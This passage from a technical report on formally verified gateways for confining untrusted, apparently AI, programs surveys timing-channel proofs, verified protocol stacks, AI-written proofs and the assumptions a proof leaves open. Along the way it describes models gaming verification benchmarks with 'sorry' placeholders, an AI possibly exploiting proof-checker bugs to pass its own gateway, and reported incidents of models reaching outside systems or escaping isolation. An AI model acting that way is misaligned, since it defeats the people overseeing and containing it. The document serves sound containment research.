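The second approach starts from a programming discipline called constant time. Despite the name, a constant-time program may take longer on some inputs than on others, as long as its secret inputs don't affect its leakage trace. This trace lists every memory address the program reads or writes and the outcome of every branch, but not the values in memory. A cache fits this model because its speed depends on which addresses a program uses, not on the values stored there.

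Conoly and colleagues added leakage traces to bedrock2 and RISC-V, the languages of the lightbulb's software. For a program that reads a public username *u* and a secret passphrase *s*, the requirement is:

There exists a function *f* such that, for every *u* and *s*, the leakage trace is *f*(*u*).

The order matters because if *f* could differ for each *s*, it could return the passphrase. Using the same *f* for all runs also lets the proof handle each run separately, whereas noninterference proofs usually compare pairs of runs.

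Choices that the source program leaves open complicate this. For example, the compiler decides where in memory to put a temporary buffer, and the buffer's address appears in the leakage trace. If the compiler may choose any address, the public inputs no longer determine the trace. The compiler could even choose the address based on a secret, which is another instance of the refinement paradox.

The solution is an unknown function, called an oracle, that chooses each address using only what the program has already leaked. A program is constant-time if its trace depends only on the public inputs and the oracle. In the first version of this definition, the trace did not record the oracle's choices, so the oracle always gave two buffers allocated in a row the same address.

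The existing bedrock2 compiler preserved constant time without any changes. Adapting its proof took one person 18 hours a week for 38 weeks. For individual programs, the extra proof took about a tenth of the effort needed to show that they used memory safely and had no undefined behaviour.

One of these programs reads a password until the user presses Enter, then checks it. It branches on whether each character is a newline, but the proof shows that the trace reveals only the password's length. The compiler theorem rules out replacing that test with a jump to one of 256 addresses, depending on the character, which would make the trace reveal the whole password.

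The final theorem is about machine code, so it protects secrets only if the processor's timing depends on nothing outside the trace. On some ARM processors, for example, the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers being multiplied. Many processors also predict which way a branch will go and speculatively execute the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the cache may still hold data from an address that depended on a secret. The Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, recover secrets from what remains in the cache.

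Compilers can also undo protection against speculative leaks. Arranz Olmos and colleagues found programs that had this protection in their source code but lost it when compiled with GCC or Jasmin, a language and compiler for cryptography. They then proved in Coq that a small experimental compiler preserves it.

### A timing contract for processors

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove the missing result for a pipelined processor with branch prediction and interrupts. Let *p* be the public data, including the program, and *s* the secrets. Trace(*p*, *s*) is the leakage trace of the machine code, and Wires(*p*, *s*) is what an observer sees on the processor's wires at each clock cycle. Leaving out external inputs, the theorem is roughly:

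If there is a function *g* such that Trace(*p*, *s*) = *g*(*p*) for every *s*, then there is a function *f* such that Wires(*p*, *s*) = *f*(*p*) for every *s*.

The rules about what may leak form a contract between software and hardware. The contract specifies what an instruction's running time may depend on, but not how long the instruction takes. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, provided the contract lists whether an input is zero as something that leaks. Its timing must not depend on anything else about those inputs.

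Interrupts are harder because a processor may finish a few more instructions before it responds to an interrupt. A malicious design could leak a secret bit by responding immediately only when the bit is 1, and an ordinary refinement proof would accept it. Granite requires the choice of when to respond to be a function of public information only. To show that such a function exists, the proof runs a second copy of the processor without the secrets, much like the copy in Parfait's emulator.

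Lau and colleagues combined the processor proof with a verified checker for constant-time programs and applied both to Salsa20, an encryption algorithm. This produced a single Rocq theorem that the program's secrets do not affect the timing of the signals on the wires. The contract no longer appears in the theorem, just as the internal interfaces do not appear in the lightbulb theorem, so a mistake in the contract would be harmless. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) reports that the work exposed such a mistake. The contract had treated values written to certain interrupt registers as secret, although the processor later jumps to the addresses they contain.

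The processor proof doesn't have to be repeated for each program, unlike Parfait's circuit proof. But the processor supports only a small set of instructions and runs only one thread at a time. The group also compiled Salsa20 with standard tools and has not yet connected the proof to the verified bedrock2 compiler.

### If the code inside is untrusted

All of these results protect a trusted program's secrets from someone outside, but an untrusted program may be designed to reveal secrets to an accomplice. For example, it can run longer when a bit of an encryption key is 1. Its leakage trace then depends on the key, so Granite's theorem doesn't apply because its assumption is false. Parfait's proof covers every possible input signal but only one program, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrary program either.

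To contain an untrusted program, the verified program therefore has to be the gateway, which takes that program's messages as input. Information-preserving refinement would keep the gateway from revealing its own secrets, such as a key it uses to authenticate messages, even if the untrusted program sent it malformed commands.

A proof using Parfait's definition would not automatically stop the untrusted program from signalling through delays. Parfait's specifications have no clock, and the emulator can observe when each message reaches the gateway. A gateway that forwarded every valid message as soon as it arrived could therefore satisfy the definition while passing on the program's timing.

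To prevent this, the specification has to determine when the gateway sends each message. In the temperature sensor example, the gateway could answer any waiting request at the start of each second and send nothing at other times. If the program has not supplied a new reading, the gateway repeats the last one. The program can still choose the reading, but it no longer controls when or whether a reply goes out.

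If the gateway and the untrusted program share a chip, the program could affect the gateway's speed by filling a shared cache, or learn about the gateway's secrets by measuring its own speed. Lau addresses this with a theorem about a multicore RISC-V design. The theorem requires programs on the chip to behave, cycle by cycle, as if each ran on a separate machine connected to the others only through a specified interface. When one program replaces another on a core, the specification treats this as discarding the old machine and starting a new one.

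The design divides shared resources between programs regardless of demand and erases leftover state when it switches programs. The proof doesn't require the programs to be constant-time, and it assumes very little about whether the processor computes correct results. It could therefore support the mediation statement for an untrusted program and cover the timing that seL4's noninterference theorem leaves out.

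## Which network protocols in real use have verified implementations, and at what cost?

The lightbulb controller and the garage-door server are small, and their developers chose languages and designs that made the proofs easier. Software that people already depend on is usually larger, and its programmers cared more about speed than proofs. Researchers have still verified parts of several protocols in everyday use, including WireGuard, TCP and TLS. The work on the SCION router goes furthest, because it covers both the protocol's design and code that another team had already written.

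### SCION's protocol in three models

SCION connects networks that belong to different organisations. A packet's route has up to three segments: one from the sender's network up to a large "core" network, one between core networks, and one down to the destination. For each network *X* on a segment, the packet carries the link where it should enter, the link where it should leave, and an authentication code:

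σ(*X*) = MAC(*K*, in, out, *id*)

*K* is a secret key that only *X*'s routers share, and nobody can compute the function MAC without it. When the networks set up a segment, each one calculates its code and then replaces *id* with *id* ⊕ σ(*X*), where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Each code therefore depends on all the earlier ones, which stops a sender from splicing together hops from different segments. A router recalculates its network's code and forwards the packet only if the result matches the code in the packet.

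Each router makes only local checks, but the goals concern whole routes. To connect the two, Pereira and colleagues built three models of the protocol in Isabelle:

1. The abstract model has no cryptography. Its attacker can join authorized segments in any order but can't alter them. Here the group proved that packets never travel in loops and never make a network carry traffic between two of its own providers, which would cost it money and earn it nothing.
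2. The concrete model adds the authentication codes and a much stronger attacker, who can read all traffic and inject any message that can be built from it and from the keys of compromised networks.
3. The decomposed model separates each router from the network around it and splits forwarding into receiving, processing and sending.

Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ be the trace sets of these models, and let Net contain the traces of a network whose routers run the verified code. Leaving out the translations between levels, the result is:

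Net ⊆ *M*₃ ⊆ *M*₂ ⊆ *M*₁

Properties of the abstract model therefore hold for the real routers, as long as the proof's assumptions do. The difficult step is proving *M*₂ ⊆ *M*₁, because the stronger attacker can build packets that the weaker one can't. The group counted only the part of a packet's route that routers would accept, then proved that this part is always authorized.

The final version of the study, from October 2025, lists four attacks on the original protocol and the five weaknesses behind them. In one attack, a sender could fabricate routes by making every hop a separate segment, because routers didn't limit the number of segments and checked too little when a packet moved from one segment to the next. SCION's developers fixed all five weaknesses and adopted an extra check that the group proposed. With that check, an attacker can create a loop only by compromising every network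 on the path.

### A permit for every packet

The code proof starts from the third model. A tool turns the model of a router into an input-output specification, which sets out the permits that the router needs for its operations. Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, then checks the code against it. In simplified form, the function that sends a packet has this specification:

{Token(*l*) ∗ Send(*l*, *c*, *p*, *l*′)} Write(*c*, *p*) {Token(*l*′)}

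Token(*l*) marks the current point in the protocol, and Send(*l*, *c*, *p*, *l*′) is a permit to send packet *p* on connection *c* at that point. A call to Write uses up both and produces Token(*l*′), which marks the next point. Tokens and permits are used only in the proof. They appear in the Go code as comments, which the compiler ignores, so they don't slow the router down.

The model of the router has an output buffer for each connection and issues one permit for each packet in a buffer. A packet can enter a buffer only through a processing step, which requires it to have valid links and a valid authentication code. If a programmer adds a line that sends each packet as soon as it arrives, Gobra rejects the program because the token is at the wrong point and because no permit exists for a packet that isn't in an output buffer. Gobra also rejects a program that sends a valid packet twice,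 because the first call removes the packet from the buffer.

The router runs many threads at once, and any of them may need a permit, so the group treats the permits as shared data. A thread takes what it needs, performs one operation and puts back what is left, all in a single indivisible step. The specification then doesn't have to describe the threads, and it could be reused for routers with a different internal structure.

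In an earlier project, *Sound Verification of Security Protocols*, Arquint, Wolf and colleagues used the method to verify a key exchange in which each side picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, from which an eavesdropper can't feasibly recover *x*. They also wrote a faulty version that sends *x* itself, which failed verification because no permit covered that message.

They then applied the method to the official Go implementation of WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted network tunnels. The verified part can exchange traffic with the full version, but the group left out protection against denial-of-service attacks because its protocol model didn't include it. They also left out load balancing and usage statistics because Gobra couldn't yet handle the concurrency involved.

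Permits restrict only functions whose specifications require one, so the proof would not rule out a library function that could send data without one. Prometheus, one of the libraries that SCION's proof relies on without verifying, collects monitoring statistics, and monitoring systems usually fetch them over the network. This is normal for a router, but in a gateway it would give data a second route out.

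### What the SCION proof cost

The 2025 version reports fourteen bugs and other issues in the router's code, one more than the 2024 preprint. The most serious was that the router did not reject packets sent from the internal network back into the same network. An attacker could have crafted a packet that the router kept sending back into that network, possibly until the router stopped working properly.

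The protocol models and their proofs fill 16,100 lines of Isabelle and took two to three person-years. Verifying the code took another 2.7 person-years and 16,700 lines of specifications and annotations, about 3.6 for every line of Go. The total is roughly five person-years, not counting the time spent extending Gobra. Isabelle checks the finished proofs in five minutes on a laptop, and Gobra checks the annotated code in 46 minutes on a desktop computer.

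Much of the work came from verifying the existing code without rewriting it. The group made only three small changes to the code, all to get around limitations of Gobra. Some functions were about 100 lines long with many branches, which made the solver too slow, so the group added an annotation that lets Gobra treat part of a function as a separate function. The developers also kept changing the router, and the group copied their changes into the verified version every week. Because Gobra checks each function separately, most of the existing proof still held after each change.

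### TCP, an Ethernet driver and IPv6

Other projects have verified less of a system, or weaker properties. TCP, which delivers data reliably and in order, is one of the two protocols that nearly all internet applications use. In *Layered Formal Verification of a TCP Stack*, Cluzel, Georgiou and colleagues took CycloneTCP, an open-source implementation for embedded devices, and rewrote a quarter of its TCP functions in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. They proved that the new code has no run-time errors and that a connection only moves between TCP's eleven states in ways the standard allows.

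Verification exposed a bug in how the original code closed connections. While the code waits for outgoing data to be sent, other tasks can use the connection, and one of them may receive a reset from the other side and mark the connection as closed. The original code could then send a closing message anyway and move the connection into a state that TCP doesn't allow after "closed". SPARK's proof tool can't precisely analyze concurrent tasks, so the team wrote an ordinary function to model what other tasks might do during the wait. With that model in place, the tool failed to prove that the move was legal.

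The rest of CycloneTCP is still in C. The team checked the part that handles incoming messages with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, and confirmed that every path ends in a legal state. But the C layers also assemble outgoing packets, and the proof doesn't cover the bytes they put in them, so a version that attached leftover memory to every packet could still satisfy everything the team proved.

Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, verified a driver for a common gigabit Ethernet card. The driver belongs to LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Pancake is a minimal language with a verified compiler, and it has dedicated operations for the memory that a driver shares with its device. The group proved that the driver:

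- uses only the card's valid addresses and writes only values the card accepts;
- follows the rules for exchanging packets with the rest of the operating system;
- passes on the address and length of every packet unchanged;
- keeps the data for sending and receiving apart.

The driver never reads the packets. It gives the card each packet's address and length, and the card fetches the data from memory. The guarantee about lengths matters for containment because a driver that gave too large a length would make the card transmit whatever came next in memory. The proof relies on a 391-line model of the card, so the real card could still behave differently.

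The work took about three person-months, and the person who wrote and verified the driver had no previous verification experience. The verified driver uses about 10% more processor time than the C version and moves data just as fast. Two gaps remain between the proof and the machine code. An unverified translator converts Pancake programs for the proof tool, and no single theorem yet connects the driver's proof to the compiler's.

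At the 2025 seL4 Summit, Gibeault, Kägi and colleagues presented a more ambitious plan in *Verified IPv6 Network Stack*. They planned to verify devices from the circuits to the application, beginning with an IPv6 stack for seL4. They were then still working on the proof for UDP, a simple protocol for sending single messages, and had only sketched the IP and Ethernet layers.

One of the properties they want to prove is that removing a header undoes adding it:

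unwrap(wrap(*m*)) = *m*

This guarantees that messages arrive intact, but it isn't enough for containment. If unwrap ignored some field of the header, wrap could put a secret there and the equation would still hold. The group also plans to prove that the C code refines an abstract specification, which could prevent this by fixing every bit of the header.

### TLS, written by AI agents

TLS is much more complicated. Project Everest, a large earlier effort, produced verified versions of many TLS components but didn't finish the proof of the handshake, in which client and server agree on keys. *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, a chapter of the online book about the proof language F*, describes how AI agents wrote a client, a server and their proofs. The work took about two weeks and $3,000 worth of GPT-5.5.

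The agents implemented one common configuration of TLS 1.3, without shortcuts such as resuming an old session. They proved that the client and server refine a state machine describing the protocol. The code and proofs come to more than 130,000 lines, from which the tools generate about 45,000 lines of C. The client and server can both communicate with OpenSSL. They use HACL*, the verified library that Parfait also used, for cryptography.

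There is no proof that an attacker can't read or forge messages, and the F* book describes the programs as not ready for production. Unverified code from OpenSSL checks certificates, and a few hundred lines of unverified C start the programs and set up the network. The verified part only fills a buffer with bytes to send, so a mistake in that C code could presumably send something else, whereas the garage-door server's theorem leaves no such gap.

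| System | Layer | Guarantee | Main trusted parts | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCION router | Routing between networks | No crashes; sends only what the protocol model permits | Libraries, compiler, operating system, hardware | About 5 person-years |
| WireGuard | Encrypted tunnels | Memory safety; messages follow a protocol model that keeps keys secret | Cryptographic and network libraries, set-up code | 3,936 lines of specification and annotation for 608 lines of Go |
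| CycloneTCP | Transport (TCP) | No run-time errors; legal changes of state | C code for the lower layers | 1,165 lines of specification and proof code in 2,266 lines of SPARK |
| Pancake driver | Ethernet driver | Correct use of the card and of packet queues | Translator, proof tool, model of the card | About 3 person-months |
| IPv6 stack | Ethernet, IP and UDP | None complete in 2025 | Not yet settled | Unfinished |
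| TLS 1.3 | Encryption | Client and server follow a state machine | Certificate checks, start-up code | About 2 weeks and $3,000 in AI fees |

### From prose to a formal specification

English documents called RFCs define most internet protocols. Someone has to translate these into mathematics, and no proof can show that the translation matches what the English means. Cluzel and colleagues found the TCP standard too imprecise to have a single formal meaning, so they had to choose an interpretation. They based their specification on the standard's diagram of connection states, which leaves out errors and anything that doesn't change the state.

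The formal model can also contain mistakes. Pereira and colleagues first modelled SCION's routers as checking packets on the way out of a network, but the real routers correctly check them on the way in. The proof exposed the mismatch, and this time the model was wrong, although the code had been wrong about the packets that the router should have rejected. A failed proof shows only that the model and the code disagree, so somebody has to check the documents to find out which one to fix. The proof will still succeed if both contain the same mistake.

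For TLS, the agents also wrote the specification, using RFC 8446 and what they already knew about the protocol. The specification is a few thousand lines long, so its developers did not rely on reading alone to check it. They tested the programs against OpenSSL, whose programmers had interpreted the same RFC independently. They also proved that the specification has sensible consequences, such as that a client and server that have recorded the same handshake messages must also have derived the same keys.

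These checks are good at finding specifications that require the wrong thing, but for containment the bigger danger is a specification that allows too much. If the TLS specification let a client add an optional field with any content, which the server ignores, the programs could still communicate with OpenSSL and both sides would still derive the same keys. Proving an upper limit on how many different messages the specification allows at each step would be a more direct test.

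### What AI changes about the cost

Verifying code used to cost far more than writing it. Zhao and colleagues cite a figure of $350 per line for verifying the C code of seL4. The AI fees for TLS come to about seven cents per line of generated C. The comparison favors the AI agents, because the seven cents exclude the time of the experts who guided them, and the agents could reuse verified cryptography and a parser generator. They also wrote new code to suit the proof, whereas the SCION group had to work with existing code. Still, the difference is a factor of several thousand, and the AI-written proof of the xv6 operating system suggests that TLS wasn't an exception.

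Success rates on benchmarks depend mainly on how much of the work is already done. In DafnyBench, a model gets a finished Dafny program with its specification and has to restore missing proof hints. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reported that success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% counts every task that at least one of the tested models solved. The best single model reached about 89%, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026).

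Writing the program as well as the proof is harder. Given only a formal specification, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks involved a single function. For most tasks, a model had five attempts and was given the error messages from the previous one. Dafny and Verus use solvers to fill in many proof steps, while Lean requires a more explicit proof.

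The rates fall sharply when the model also has to write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) collected results in November for VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust. Starting from an English description, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.51% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1.88%. The paper's own system, in which several copies of Opus 4.7 divide the work and repair failed proofs, reached 7.79%. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (April 2026) tested seven open-weight models on eleven problems in Dafny. Without extra help, five of the models verified nothing. The best model, Gemma 4-31B, solved six problems within five tries.

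These figures are weak evidence of the limits of AI agents. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have since come out, and the TLS agents had two weeks and a carefully prepared method rather than a few attempts.

### What people still have to read

Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, as long as the proof checker has really checked every step. Lean, for example, has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. Models in the vericoding tests tried this and other shortcuts, so the researchers searched each answer for known tricks before accepting it.

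They also had to read the specifications. Even in their own benchmark, a few specifications had trivial solutions, some because an AI system had dropped a condition in translation and others because the human authors had left one out.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another group's method for generating Dafny programs, using Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what a function must achieve. The examples in the prompt had none either. Dafny had therefore checked that these programs were well formed and would terminate, but not that they computed the right answer.

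A specification can also be too weak, as the sensor's first three rules were. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 14.82% of the VeriContest programs it verified still failed hidden tests.

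The method behind the TLS proof is meant to minimize how much people have to read. F*'s *Stateful Services* introduces it with a calculator that receives commands such as "push 5" and "add" over a network. The book first defines, for any service, what it means for a program to refine a state machine. People review this definition once. For each new service, they read only its state machine and the line that connects it to the program. An agent wrote about 4,500 lines of program and proof for the calculator, and nobody had to read them.

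The proof keeps a record of all the bytes the program has received and sent, and this record must match a legal run of the state machine. The general definition also requires every later record to extend the earlier ones. Otherwise, a program could send something forbidden and then replace the record with a legal one.

The calculator's state machine takes a few dozen lines, which a person can check in one sitting. TLS takes thousands, and a mistake in any of them could let the client or server send something it shouldn't. A gateway's designers can choose a simpler protocol than TLS, such as the sensor's, which has only four rules in its specification.

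## What must be true outside the proof for the guarantee to hold?

A short specification is easier to check than a long one, but reading it cannot show that a particular machine obeys it. The theorem is about mathematical objects, namely a specification, a program and a model of the hardware. To apply it to a real gateway, the owners have to assume six things:

1. The specification allows only what its authors meant to allow.
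2. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. The models of the processor and the network card match how those parts behave.
4. The factory made the chip that the designers designed.
5. The gateway runs the software that somebody verified.
6. No other path leads out of the machine.

If any of these is false, the untrusted program may be able to send something forbidden, however carefully the proof's authors worked.

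### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep the copies consistent. The group read the code and tested the servers under conditions such as lost, duplicated and reordered packets. They found 16 bugs:

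| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The protocols themselves | 0 |

The last row is good evidence for verification, because the group searched for bugs for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. A sample of one year's bug reports from four similar unverified systems included twelve protocol bugs. The group warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users.

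Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. A crash alone would not break confinement, because a crashed gateway sends nothing, but two of these bugs could also let out data that should have been blocked. In Chapar, a message too large for one packet failed to go out, but a library function kept the first part in a buffer, where it could be joined to a later message. The group constructed a case in which the receiving server accepted the combined packet and stored data that no client had sent. In a gateway, this bug could attach leftover data to a permitted message. In Verdi, spaces and newlines separated commands, but the code didn't distinguish these from spaces and newlines in a client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. In a gateway, a forbidden message could get out the same way.

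The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code. This supports the approach of the MIT devices, whose proofs cover the driver as well as the application.

A more recent test had a similar result. *lean-zip* is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent ran 105 million fuzzing tests on the library in April 2026. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it. One was in a parser for archive files, which had no proof, and could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To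 store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2^64. For *n* = 2^64 − 1, the calculation was:

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserved a 23-byte buffer but let the program read far more data into it. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the error.

### A specification that allows too much

Designers can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that a proof will then show that the system enforces the wrong boundary. If the designers of a gateway classified its maintenance port as internal, for example, the specification would place no limits on what leaves through that port, and the proof would still succeed. Writing a specification does at least force designers to state where their boundaries are, and earlier than they otherwise would.

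Specifications can also get weaker over time. When a proof fails, an organisation can fix the code or relax the specification until the proof passes. *After Cheap Discovery* warns that relaxing the specification under pressure to release a product can look like ordinary engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing such changes as carefully as changes to the code. In the temperature sensor example, deleting the rule about identifiers would make a failed proof pass and reopen the leak through that field.

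One way to find such gaps is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues did this with IronFleet, whose servers ignored duplicate requests although the specification didn't require it. They disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. Fonseca's group then built a tool that makes such changes at random. For the three functions they tried, the tool needed 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts on average to find a change with the same effect.

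For the sensor, a tester could delete the line that compares the identifier in a reply with the one in the request. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would be missing a rule. But this method only finds rules that the program follows and the specification leaves out. It misses any restriction that nobody thought of, because the program has no line enforcing it for the tester to delete.

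### A proof checker that accepts false proofs

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a proof of 0 = 1 will accept a proof of any statement. Someone could then "prove" that a gateway obeys the sensor's four rules even if it forwards everything.

The guarantee holds only if the proof checker doesn't accept false proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Kumar's code relied on a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. In some definitions, the kernel didn't check that an operation for extracting part of a data structure was being applied to the right kind of structure. The code used this to make the kernel assign a value the wrong type, which led to a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan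 identified the bug three days later, and Lean's creator submitted a fix the same day. Brossard used the bug to prove 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

A second, independently written checker had also accepted Kumar's proof. It didn't have the same bug, according to Lean (2026), but Kumar had exploited an unrelated bug in it at the same time. Using two checkers therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

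Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Rocq, which the MIT group used for its devices, has had similar problems. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes a bug in which, if one part of a file turned off a safety check, the check could stay off after that part ended, even though Rocq reported that it was on. Red Hat lists another bug that let Rocq accept a function that never finishes, which produced a number equal to its own successor.

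How much these bugs matter depends on who writes the proof. An honest author is very unlikely to run into them. Kumar's proof needed two expressions engineered to have the same hash, the short code that Lean uses to compare expressions quickly, and Hulin's bug needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Bugs like these therefore probably don't affect the proofs about seL4 and the lightbulb. But an AI system that writes the proof for its own gateway might search for such bugs. Lean's developers recommend checking proofs that may be dishonest with a separate tool called comparator, which blocked Hulin's bug but not Kumar's. Owners can also keep the proof and check it again whenever someone fixes the checker.

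The software around a checker can fail in simpler ways. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, which could show no errors even if the solver had crashed, and then marked the program as verified. Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because every program passed, including ones that asserted something false, even though incompatible libraries prevented the solver supplied with IronFleet from starting. A simple precaution is to give the tools a false statement occasionally and check that they reject it.

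### Models of the processor and the network card

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions about hardware and low-level code. The table's second column gives the consequence of each for a gateway.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | The kernel could mishandle the switch from one program to another |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | The theorems might not apply to this machine at all |
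| Caches and address translation work and don't affect the kernel's behaviour | The kernel could act on old data or the wrong part of memory |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | The proof would begin from a state that the machine never reached |
| The developers found every condition under which the kernel can safely use virtual memory | The kernel could corrupt its own data |
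| No device misuses direct access to memory | A device could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can flow | Secrets could leak through the channels it leaves out |

Only the confidentiality proof needs the last assumption, which seL4 states is false because the model leaves out timing. The list omits the compiler because automatic tools verify its output for some processors.

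The assumption about devices is especially important for a gateway because network cards commonly use direct memory access. A faulty driver could give the card the wrong address and make it transmit an encryption key. The seL4 proofs therefore apply to such a machine only if someone also verifies the driver. Some computers have an IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, but then the owners have to assume that it works and is configured correctly. The Pancake driver's proof rules out some of these driver errors, although it relies on a model of the card.

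Spectre is a case in which the model of the processor was too simple. Suppose a program has a table *A* with 16 entries and a second table *B*, and runs this line when it receives a number *i*:

if *i* < 16, load *B*[64 × *A*[*i*]]

If *i* is 5,000, nothing is loaded, according to the processor's instruction manual. A proof based on the manual can therefore show that the program never touches the secret byte stored where *A*[5000] would be. But a processor that predicts *i* < 16 may start loading before it has finished the comparison. It reads the secret byte, then loads from one of 256 places in *B*, depending on the byte's value. When the comparison shows that the prediction was wrong, the processor discards both results, but the data from *B* stays in the cache. An attacker who can time a read of each of the 256 places will find one faster than the others, which reveals all eight bits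 of the secret.

Some proofs that a program keeps a secret assume that the processor follows its manual. Spectre leaks secrets through the processor's caches without violating that assumption, because the manual didn't mention caches. The proofs were still correct after Spectre was discovered, but they no longer justified the conclusion that the secret was safe.

Memory can also behave in ways that the model excludes. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. If the gateway's data is in those cells, the program can alter it without breaking the kernel's rules on write access.

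Both attacks rely on shared hardware, which is a reason to put the gateway on a separate, simple chip with its own memory and no speculative execution. The untrusted program can then reach the gateway only through the wires connecting the two. A proof like Parfait's covers every digital signal on those wires, so the owners can assume less about the program's own computer. They still have to assume that signals stay within the voltages the chip was built for, because the model contains only ones and zeros.

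### The chip and the software on it

A proof about a chip's design does not cover faults introduced at the factory, whether by accident or on purpose. Suppose someone adds a small circuit that waits for a particular 64-bit number and then connects the gateway's input straight to its output. A tester trying a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all, but the untrusted program could open the gateway at once if its author knew the number.

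Inspecting a chip closely enough to find such a circuit is difficult and may destroy the chip, so the owners would have to install a different one that they haven't inspected. They could instead use an FPGA, as the lightbulb does. Its manufacturer doesn't know in advance which circuit the customer will load, so targeted tampering is harder to plan, but using an FPGA adds its tools to the trusted computing base.

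Another option is to connect two gateways from different manufacturers in series. If the outer one is sound, nothing forbidden leaves. If only the inner one is sound, the outer one can reveal no more than it has received, like the black side of the encryption controller. The two gateways shouldn't share a specification that nobody else has checked, since any mistake in it could end up in both.

The proof applies to specific bytes of software, so the gateway must hold exactly those bytes. Its owners can check this by comparing a hash of the verified software with a hash of what is in the gateway's storage. The comparison is only as reliable as the component that reads the storage. If the gateway calculates its own hash, malicious software on it could report the expected value. To avoid this, the owners can have a separate device read the storage directly, or they can keep the software in memory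 that nobody can rewrite.

Updates to the gateway need care for the same reason. The gateway theorem covers every program *u* but only one gateway *g*. If the untrusted program can install an update, it chooses *g* as well, and the theorem no longer applies. Another advantage of a very simple protocol is that its gateway may never need updating, which avoids this problem.

### Other ways out

Even a perfect gateway controls only its own connection. The theorem is that every trace at the verified port belongs to *P*, and this remains true whatever traces occur at other ports. A laptop may have WiFi, Bluetooth and USB ports besides its network socket. A virtual machine may be able to reach shared storage, a logging service or a misconfigured network.

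Four incidents that Anthropic reported in September 2026 show what can happen if this assumption is wrong. In each, its AI models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, which the instructions described as having no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

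Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic began reviewing old tests in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. A later search started from about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

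Anthropic distinguishes these incidents from one at OpenAI, in which models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A proof can rule out vulnerabilities in the software it covers, so verification might prevent an escape like OpenAI's. But it would not have stopped traffic over a connection that nobody had included in the design.

seL4's tools can prove that the software configuration matches a diagram of the permitted connections, but nobody can prove that a room contains no spare cable. Owners can remove radios and unused ports, list every remaining wire and try to reach the outside from inside the machine. A simple attempt of that kind would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It might not reveal a path that works only at certain times or needs a special sequence of messages, so the safest hardware has few parts that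 could communicate at all.

### Physical side channels

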